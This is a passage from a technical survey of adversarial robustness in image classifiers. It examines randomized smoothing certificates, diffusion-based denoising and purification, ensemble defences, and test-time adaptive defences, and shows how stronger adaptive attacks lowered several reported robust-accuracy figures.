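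Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, found a similar pattern in image retrieval, where a model has to find other pictures of the same building. Without a defence, all three DINOv2 sizes scored below 1.6 out of 100 at an attack budget of 3/255. Reducing each colour channel to three levels before the image reached the model raised the scores to 72.0, 82.8 and 88.9, from the smallest model to the largest. The attack in these tests did not account for the colour reduction. They tested only the smallest model against an attack that did, and its score fell from 72.0 to 67.6.

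## Randomized smoothing: what more samples can prove

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and uses the network's accuracy under noise to certify robustness. More copies make the certificate stronger, but only up to a limit that depends on the network and the amount of noise.

### The vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as

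$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The base classifier f can be any network. The noise ξ is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every colour value, so σ = 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 colour levels. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p_A is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

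can change g's answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.32.

The proof uses the worst case among all base classifiers with the same p_A at x, which is the one that would lose votes fastest. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation δ. Moving the image by δ moves all the noisy copies toward that boundary, and the winning label's share of the votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.25 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority, and one of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%.

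Ford and colleagues' relation for linear classifiers has the same form. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any network, no perturbation smaller than the radius can change the vote.

Brau and colleagues explain the result in terms of Lipschitz constants. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability of a label under noise gives a score whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ for any base classifier. The certified radius is the margin, Φ⁻¹(p_A), divided by this bound. A larger network doesn't change the bound, so it can increase the radius only by raising p_A.

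### Turning votes into a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh set of n copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that the bound implies. Otherwise abstain.

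Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p_A is 1. The chance that all n votes agree is p_Aⁿ, which is less than 0.1% if p_A is below 0.001^(1/n). That value is therefore the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence. Nine unanimous votes can't certify anything, because the bound is still below one half.

The table gives the certifiable radius for a unanimous vote and for one in which 90% of the copies agree.

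| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A, unanimous | Radius, unanimous | Radius, 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 1.26σ |
| No limit | 1 | no limit | 1.28σ |

Going from 100 noisy copies to 100,000 takes a thousand times as much compute and raises the highest certifiable radius only about 2.5 times. The gain is smaller when 90% of the copies get the same label. The first tenfold increase then adds 0.35σ, but the last adds only 0.03σ because by that point the certified radius is already close to its true value. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses the gap between the two with the central limit theorem, under which the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of copies.

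### What extra copies leave unchanged

More samples improve the estimate of g but don't change g, which depends only on the network and σ. If 90% of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, no number of samples will certify a radius above 1.28σ.

A defender who only wants a prediction can use far fewer samples than one who wants a certificate. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained when the vote was too close. With 100 samples per image, it classified 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000, it classified 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. The extra samples raised the share of correct answers by four percentage points and the share of wrong answers by seven.

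An attacker can also try to make the deployed classifier abstain. Suppose a perturbation inside the certified radius lowers the winning label's probability to 53%. The ideal smoothed classifier still gives the right label. But with 100 copies and a failure rate of 0.1%, the deployed classifier needs at least 67 votes to answer, so it will abstain more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it will almost always answer. Extra samples help against this attack by bringing the deployed classifier closer to the ideal one.

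The certificate can also be much smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which inputs are single numbers and the base classifier answers −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies of the input 0 get the answer +1, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. Moving the input in either direction only increases that majority, so no perturbation can change the vote. Unlimited sampling would still certify only 0.1, because some other base classifier with the same 54% would lose its majority just beyond that radius. A larger certificate requires more information about the base classifier than its vote on one input.

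Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use the votes for the runner-up label and the base network's Lipschitz constant as extra information. If the leading label has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the standard procedure abstains, but a formula with both probabilities gives a radius of about 0.58σ. This formula needs a confidence bound for every class, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes each bound has to be very conservative, so they group the rare labels to reduce the number of bounds. They also derive a new certified radius from the Lipschitz constant.

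### Noise against clean accuracy

Doubling σ doubles every radius in the earlier table without more samples. Doubling the unanimous limit from 3.8σ to 7.6σ by sampling alone would take more than 500 trillion copies. But heavier noise makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 using a 110-layer residual network, trained separately for each noise level, and 100,000 copies per image. The columns after clean accuracy show the share of images classified correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least the stated value.

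| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Highest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius just under 1.0. A million copies would raise that limit to 1.09, but an image could reach 1.0 only if at least about 99.997% of all possible noisy copies agreed. For a defender who needs a radius of 1.0, adding more noise works better, although it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points at σ = 0.50.

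The base classifier has to train on noisy images too. When Cohen and colleagues trained it at one noise level and smoothed it at another, certified accuracy fell, and too little training noise seemed worse than too much.

### Pretrained denoisers and the effect of size

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. The certificate remains valid because Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier combined.

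In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model, a generative model that learns to recover images from many levels of noise. They chose the diffusion step whose noise matched σ, ran the model once and passed its estimate of the original image to a standard classifier. For ImageNet, they combined a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier.

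At σ = 0.25, this system reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 67% and 49% with the same noise. At a radius of 1.0, the best certified accuracy was 54.3% for this system and 37% for the ResNet-50. The gain came from better votes, since Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 copies per image, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues.

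The advantage almost disappeared at a radius of 3.0, where the system certified 13.1% of images, compared with 12% for the ResNet-50 and 23.4% for the best specially trained system. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds false details that can change the image's class.

Each vote also takes more compute. On CIFAR-10, their system had a 50-million-parameter denoiser and an 87-million-parameter vision transformer, and processed 825 copies per second on an A100 GPU. At that speed, a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, compared with 15 seconds for Cohen and colleagues on an older GPU.

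The ImageNet system has over 30 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, but its size did not necessarily cause the improvement. A small test on CIFAR-10 gives some idea of how much the classifier's size contributed. Carlini and colleagues kept the denoiser the same and compared the transformer with a WideResNet-28-10, before and after fine-tuning each on denoised images.

| Classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
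|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 36 million | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| Transformer | 87 million | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| WideResNet, fine-tuned | 36 million | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | 87 million | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the transformer led the smaller network by 7.3 points at a radius of 0.5. It had also trained on a much larger image collection, so size alone doesn't explain the lead. After fine-tuning, the lead fell to 1.7 points, and at a radius of 1.0 the smaller network was slightly ahead. Most of the original gap came from differences in how well the classifiers labeled denoised images, which a little training could correct.

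No experiment varied the size of the denoiser, but the range of noise it was trained on affected accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, the transformer classified 60.1% of images correctly when the denoiser had been trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% when it had been trained on the full range.

They also tried running the denoiser repeatedly. The usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step, and it made images harder to classify. A method without the added noise, which ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy, worked better. At σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for the WideResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the larger transformer, reducing the transformer's lead from 15 points to 0.2.

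A defender limited to 100,000 runs of the denoiser could use this method on only about 2,900 copies, which lowers the unanimous limit from 3.8σ to 2.8σ. The method may still be worthwhile at high noise, since very few images get near the limit, but this remains untested because Carlini and colleagues didn't measure certified accuracy with the repeated method.

### Predicting the radius without sampling

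Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. In *RRISE* (June 2026), Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate that certifying all 50,000 test images at this rate would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Their method does most of the sampling in advance. They classify 10,000 noisy copies of every training image, then train a surrogate network to predict the resulting vote shares from the unaltered image. A new image then needs only one pass.

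The preparation takes about 500 million passes on CIFAR-10, so the method saves compute only after about 50,000 new images. Compared with a method that adjusts the number of copies for each image, it saves compute only after about 210,000 images.

The surrogate can overestimate p_A. Park and colleagues therefore compare its predictions with sampled votes on calibration images and choose a correction δ (a probability here, not a perturbation), which they subtract from every later prediction. The radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ), where q_A is the surrogate's predicted share for its top label.

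Using the surrogate changes the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues' 0.1% failure rate applies to each input separately, including one an attacker has chosen. The surrogate's failure rate is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an attacker has no reason to draw from that distribution. The certificate also covers the smoothed classifier's vote, but the user sees the surrogate's label, which might change on a perturbed image even though the vote would not.

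The main tests also allow a 25% failure rate. At a 1% failure rate, the correction is 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.66 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Subtracting it puts even a prediction of 1 below one half, so no image in either dataset can be certified. On CIFAR-10 the correction is 0.40, which limits the certified radius to about 0.06. With the same noise and failure rate, sampling 10,000 copies can certify a radius of up to about 0.83.

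Park and colleagues report that their certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling. But for CIFAR-100 they list the same 33.91% at every failure rate, including 1%, where no certificate is possible. They seem to have calculated certified accuracy before subtracting the correction. This probably matters little on CIFAR-10, where the correction at a 25% failure rate is only 0.02.

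In their sampling baselines on CIFAR-10, again with a 25% failure rate, 500 copies certified 70.98% of images at some positive radius and 10,000 copies certified 70.88%. This suggests that a defender who doesn't need large radii can save compute more simply, by sampling far fewer copies.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still chooses the label by vote, but predicts whether a certificate exists. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, this reduces the total from 2,000 passes to 51, with 50 for the vote and one for the certificate. It certifies fewer images than full sampling unless the defender resorts to sampling when the prediction fails, which adds back some of the passes. Its guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of noise from a locally linear approximation of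 the network. It reports nearly tenfold faster certification, but unlike counting votes, this calculation requires an assumption about the network.

### Certificates from a single pass

A deterministic 1-Lipschitz network gives a certificate after one pass, whereas smoothing at 99.9% confidence needs at least ten. The 1-Lipschitz network is therefore clearly better when the defender can run only one pass.

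With more samples, smoothing can outperform deterministic certification because its base network doesn't have to obey a Lipschitz limit. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares the two on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.17, smoothing an unconstrained network with 120 samples gave better results than the deterministic method. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz-limited network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to do better and took about 2,000 times as long per image. Its advantage at 120 samples therefore came from a more accurate base network, not a tighter certificate.

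On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned transformer with a diffusion denoiser has 65.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network from Hu and colleagues has 55.8% at a smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). The smoothed system gives stronger certificates, but it runs two networks 100,000 times per certificate, while LipNeXt runs once.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's guarantee is only probabilistic, which they consider unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that greater confidence would require many more samples. No finite number of samples reduces the failure rate to zero, but when the vote is unanimous, reducing it from 0.1% to 0.001% takes only 1.67 times as many samples for the same radius.

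### ℓ2 certificates and ℓ∞ budgets

All these radii, like those of 1-Lipschitz networks, are in the ℓ2 norm, so they can't be compared directly with AutoAttack results at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or 4/255. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one ImageNet colour value by 255 levels, or 1,000 values by eight levels each. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight levels to every value, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

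An ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, where d is the number of input values (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*). For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 2.3/255. Guaranteeing 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues' best classifier certified 14% of images at 1.5. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only a third of 1/255.

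Higher resolution doesn't solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an image has twice as many pixels along each side, a defender can double the noise, average each 2×2 block of pixels and get the same predictions with twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

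## Ensembles, random passes and test-time adaptation under stronger attacks

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof of how large a perturbation its vote can withstand. Other methods that use extra compute at inference usually have no such proof, so the evidence for their robustness is only as strong as the attacks researchers have tried.

### When seven votes are worth one

If a perturbation fools each of seven networks with probability 30%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 12.6% of the time, so voting raises robust accuracy from 70% to 87.4%. If all seven fail on the same images, voting doesn't help. In an intermediate case, 20% of images fool every network, and each network errs independently on 12.5% of the rest. Each network still errs on 30% of all images, but the vote is right on 79.5%, and adding more networks could never raise that above 80%.

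Even independent errors don't help much against an attacker who can see all seven networks. The first calculation assumes one fixed perturbation, but the attacker can choose among many. If each candidate has a 12.6% chance of fooling the ensemble, an attacker who tries 50 on the same image has a 99.9% chance that at least one works. Against a single network, about 19 tries would give the same chance. Using seven networks means the attacker needs 2.6 times as many tries, each with seven times the compute, but almost every image still has a damaging perturbation.

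Averaging could also make the classifier's output less steep. The gradient of an averaged score is the average of the members' gradients. If seven gradients of equal length are mutually perpendicular, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. With the same margin, the attacker then needs an ℓ2 perturbation about 2.6 times as long. If all seven point the same way, averaging doesn't shorten the gradient. Attacks often transfer from one network to another, which suggests that networks trained on the same images have gradients that point in largely similar directions.

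Voting over repeated noisy passes through one network can also lower accuracy, because it amplifies whichever answer is already ahead. A majority of 51 independent passes is right about 93% of the time if each pass is right 60% of the time, but only about 7% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with a network that had noise added between its layers. Under weak attacks, 50 passes were about eight points more accurate than one. Under strong attacks, they were less accurate than one, probably because a single pass is sometimes right by chance and a majority rarely is.

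### Two networks trained as one

*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) compared ensembles with single networks of about the same size on CIFAR-10. It compared a pair of WideResNets of depth 28 and width 10 with a single network of width 15, which has slightly more than twice the parameters of one network in the pair. The pair and the single network therefore roughly match in parameters, inference compute and compute per training step. All the networks in the table were adversarially trained with seven attack steps, and the final test used 500 steps of PGD at 8/255.

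| Classifier | Relative size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, width 10 | 1 | 84% | 44% | 48% |
| One network, width 15 | about 2 | 85% | 47% | 45% |
| Two networks, trained separately | 2 | not given | 47% | not given |
| Two networks, trained together | 2 | 87% | 52% | 40% |

Averaging two separately trained networks did no better than widening one. The five-point gain came from training the pair together, with each training attack aimed at their averaged prediction. Without adversarial training, ensembling gave no real protection. The pair's robust accuracy fell from 38% after 20 attack steps to 2% after 500.

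A jointly trained ensemble is perhaps better thought of as one network with several branches than as a group of classifiers that each work well alone. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four networks together and then tested each separately. Individual networks had clean accuracy of 49% to 79% and robust accuracy of 24% to 44%, while the full ensemble reached 88% and 50%. They suggest that each network may be most confident on the images where it is most robust, so that it dominates the average there, but they didn't test this. Going from two networks to four didn't improve accuracy under 20-step PGD, which was 52% for both ensembles.

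This is the best evidence here that an ensemble can beat a larger network that uses the same compute. But it comes from one dataset and used PGD attacks, because AutoAttack did not exist yet. Better training has since raised a single WideResNet-28-10 to 67.7% robust accuracy, so the advantage of separate branches could be smaller or gone with modern training.

Another positive result comes from ensembles whose members don't all perform the same task. In an ensemble with error-correcting output codes, each class has a binary code, and each member predicts part of the code. The ensemble then chooses the class whose code best matches the predictions. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) found these ensembles more robust to adaptive attacks than regular ensembles of convolutional networks, and improved them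 further with adversarial training designed for them. They also observe that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

### One network chosen at random

A randomized ensemble stores several networks but runs only one, chosen at random, for each prediction, so it uses no more inference compute than a single network. Boosted adversarial training, a method from 2020, builds a two-network ensemble of this kind by adversarially training one network in the usual way and then training a second on attacks against the first. It appeared to add about 15 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

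In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this gain came from a flaw in the original evaluation, which ran PGD on the average loss of the two networks. This seems like the right adaptive attack, and noisy gradients weren't the problem because the average over two networks can be computed exactly.

PGD on the average loss can miss a successful attack even with two linear classifiers. Suppose both label an image correctly, their decision boundaries are each at distance 1 from the image in perpendicular directions, and the attacker may move the image by up to 1.2 in the ℓ2 norm. Moving straight toward either boundary crosses it, so one classifier errs and expected accuracy falls to 50%. But PGD follows the gradient of the average loss, which points diagonally between the two boundaries. A diagonal move of 1.2 covers only 0.85 of the distance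 to each boundary and fools neither classifier, so measured accuracy stays at 100%. More attack steps won't help, because with the usual logistic loss the average loss is higher after the diagonal move than after a move straight toward one boundary.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that goes through an ensemble's networks one at a time. It adjusts the perturbation to fool the current network and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for two-class linear classifiers that all label the image correctly, this attack finds a damaging perturbation whenever one exists. For deep networks, the attack uses a linear approximation at each step and has no such guarantee. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

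| Architecture | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, PGD on average loss | Random pair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

In every row, the pair's accuracy was at least eight points higher than the single network's under the old attack and lower under the new one. The same reversal occurred on ImageNet and two other datasets. Ten random restarts made the old attack slightly weaker, as the example would suggest, so a check for convergence would have missed the problem. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the pair used each network, accuracy under their attack was highest when the pair always used the first, so the defender would have done better without the second.

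They also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on attacks built against the others but completely vulnerable to attacks built against itself. If an attacker could fool only one network at a time, choosing among the three at random would give about 58% accuracy. The new attack reduced accuracy to 14.9%, so for many images a single perturbation must have fooled two or three of the networks. Low transfer, where an attack on one network usually fails on the others, therefore doesn't rule out a perturbation that fools them all.

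### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble inside one network. Their classifier receives four versions of the image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. It also makes a separate prediction from each of many intermediate layers, because the researchers had found that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, many earlier layers still predict dog.

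With plain averaging, one badly fooled layer could dominate the result. If three layers give "car" scores of 0, 0 and 30, the mean is 10 because of a single layer. The aggregation rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers from all of that class's scores. It then takes the median or third-highest resulting score for each class. The whole procedure still takes only one forward pass.

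Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifier, without adversarial training, reached about 72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, both above the best published results at the time. Attacks on the classifier also produced recognisable features of the target class instead of noise, which the researchers took as a further sign of robustness.

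Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the official code to train the version of the defense without adversarial training. They then attacked it at 8/255 with increasingly strong methods, using 100 test images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
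| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD built against a copy with plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the attack. The resulting perturbations also worked against the real defence, which still used CrossMax. CrossMax had made the gradients much less useful to the attacker without eliminating adversarial perturbations.

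A simple test could have revealed this earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a damaging perturbation nearby, then ran the original evaluation. It found one for only 60% of the images, so a failed attack in that evaluation was very weak evidence of robustness. The recognisable features were also misleading, because some easily fooled networks, like many robust ones, have gradients that look meaningful to people.

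The first version of the re-test reported almost no robustness, but it had a serious error of its own. Its code ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the result and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, published the corrected figures above, and now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

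Fort argues that the defence is still meaningfully robust. A stronger version that uses all 54 layers had a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks. Fort also objects that some of the successful attacks change what people see, as with the lecture audience mentioned earlier. Both points have some merit. An ordinary network would score close to zero, and a score measured on 100 images has a margin of error of several points either way. But the two sides now disagree about whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is nearer 14% or 20%, both well below the 48% originally claimed.

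### Nine defences that adapt to each input

The defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022 run an optimisation or a similar iterative process for every prediction. Some alter the image before it reaches the classifier, and others alter the network's activations or parameters. The table orders them by running time relative to the underlying network. Robust accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or 2/255 for the defence that corrects activations.

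| What the defence does for each input | Relative time | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Takes one step to make the image look clean to a jointly trained discriminator | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
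| Changes the image until a separate discriminator finds it less suspicious | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Changes the image to raise the total loss over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects activations at each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Denoises the image in ten runs of a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Changes the image so that altered copies have consistent features | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
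| Changes the image so that two altered copies get similar predictions | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine methods had higher robust accuracy than their underlying network, one matched it and four had lower. The four that improved all started from networks with robust accuracy below 8%. None of the five that started from an adversarially trained network improved on it.

Croce and colleagues used about 1,000 images per test, so the losses of one or two points could be chance. They also applied the fifth defence in the table to two other adversarially trained networks, and accuracy barely changed (59.2% before and after on one, 45.0% and 45.2% on the other). This suggests that the defence had no effect, rather than a harmful one. The 5.5-point loss from the separate discriminator is harder to attribute to chance, and a similar loss occurred on CIFAR-100.

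Raising the classifier's confidence in its current label could not have made it more robust, because doing so moves no decision boundary. If an attacker has already made the classifier label a horse as a deer, the defence only makes it more certain of that label. But the defence also makes the classifier very confident almost everywhere, which leaves little signal for attacks based on gradients or scores. An attack that used only the predicted labels succeeded equally often with and without the defence.

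The slowest defence, at 518 times the running time, tries 11 limits on how far it may change the image and takes five optimisation steps for each. Its designers had tested it with a one-step attack built against the underlying network. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole process for 1,000 steps, using gradients from the intermediate images as well as the final one, and accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

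Similar mistakes lay behind most of the inflated figures. Some designers built attacks against the underlying network without its defence, often using AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails. Others replaced the defence's gradient with a crude approximation or ignored its randomness. An approximate gradient was enough to cut the accuracy of the defence that corrects activations from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same number of steps, although its designers had argued that an adaptive attack wasn't feasible. A better version of PGD lowered the accuracy to 5.6%.

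The generative denoiser gave the best result in the table, raising an ordinary network's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* later measured 33.5% with a different attack, so the figure seems fairly reliable. But each prediction took 176 times as long as with the classifier alone, and adversarially trained networks of the same size exceeded 60% in a single pass. Croce and colleagues still consider adaptation at prediction time promising, and suggest that its heavy computation could become an advantage if attacking it required even more.

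### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models made purification look much stronger. Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, first add noise to the image,

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,\xi,$$

where x is the possibly attacked image, ξ is Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 toward 0 as the amount of noise grows. A pretrained diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

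The noise is meant to hide the perturbation. At the level Nie and colleagues used for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a is about 0.90. With colour values scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 of the 255 colour levels, while the perturbation is at most eight. The diffusion model, which was trained only on unattacked images, then has to fill in the lost detail. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image, so clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy rises only up to a point.

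Two theorems support the design, but neither of them guarantees robustness. One shows that as noise increases, the distribution of attacked images never moves further from the distribution of clean ones. The other limits the distance between the purified image and the clean original to

$$\|\hat x-x\|\;\le\;\|\delta\|+(\text{terms that grow with the noise}).$$

The bound still includes the full length of the attacker's perturbation, δ, so it allows a purified image that is just as far from the original as the attacked one was. An attacker who knows the process can also look for perturbations that steer the diffusion model toward details of another class.

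Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.6% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 and 71.3% with a WideResNet-70-16, about five points above the best networks adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure reached 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. DiffPure also needed no retraining for new kinds of attack. One setting scored 70.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks and 55.0% under attacks that slightly warp the image. Networks adversarially trained against only one of these attacks did badly against at least one of the others.

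The weak point was the gradient. Storing every intermediate result of the purification takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the process. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate in practice. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim instead computed ordinary gradients through a shortened version of the process. PGD with averages of these gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to the 46.8% mentioned earlier. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with the better gradients left accuracy nearly 17 points higher, at 63.6%.

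| Method | Weaker attack | Stronger attack by Lee and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| The earlier generative denoiser | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion method | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO, which predicts clean colour values | 47.2% | 0.0% |

GDMP fell so far partly because its guidance keeps the purified image close to the input. This preserves the picture's content, but it also helps preserve any attack in the input. Without guidance, GDMP scored 38.4%. With a stronger form of guidance, clean accuracy rose to 93.8% and robust accuracy fell to 6.9%.

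Later evaluations broadly agree with Lee and Kim. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their designers had claimed. Lee and Kim measured 51.1% for DiffPure with the larger classifier, and *ADBM* lowered this to 45.8% by computing gradients through the full process. Because *ADBM* used a stronger attack, its figure can't be compared with Lee and Kim's 46.8% for the smaller classifier, but it leaves little reason to think the larger classifier helped much.

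### What more purification adds

In Lee and Kim's experiments, averaging over several independent purification runs improved clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same. At a high noise level, averaging 40 runs raised accuracy by 8.2 points on unaltered images but did not raise it under attack. Purifying the image several times in a row raised robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell steadily.

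Randomness also seemed to help a lot in the original tests. Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy under attack with their random denoising process and 39.9% with a deterministic one, and they attributed the gap partly to the protection that randomness provides. When Lee and Kim attacked random and deterministic versions with ordinary gradients, the random version led by 7.6 points at one noise level (44.8% against 37.2%) and trailed by 0.9 points at a higher one. Much of the original 31-point gap probably came from a difference in how well the attack worked on the two versions.

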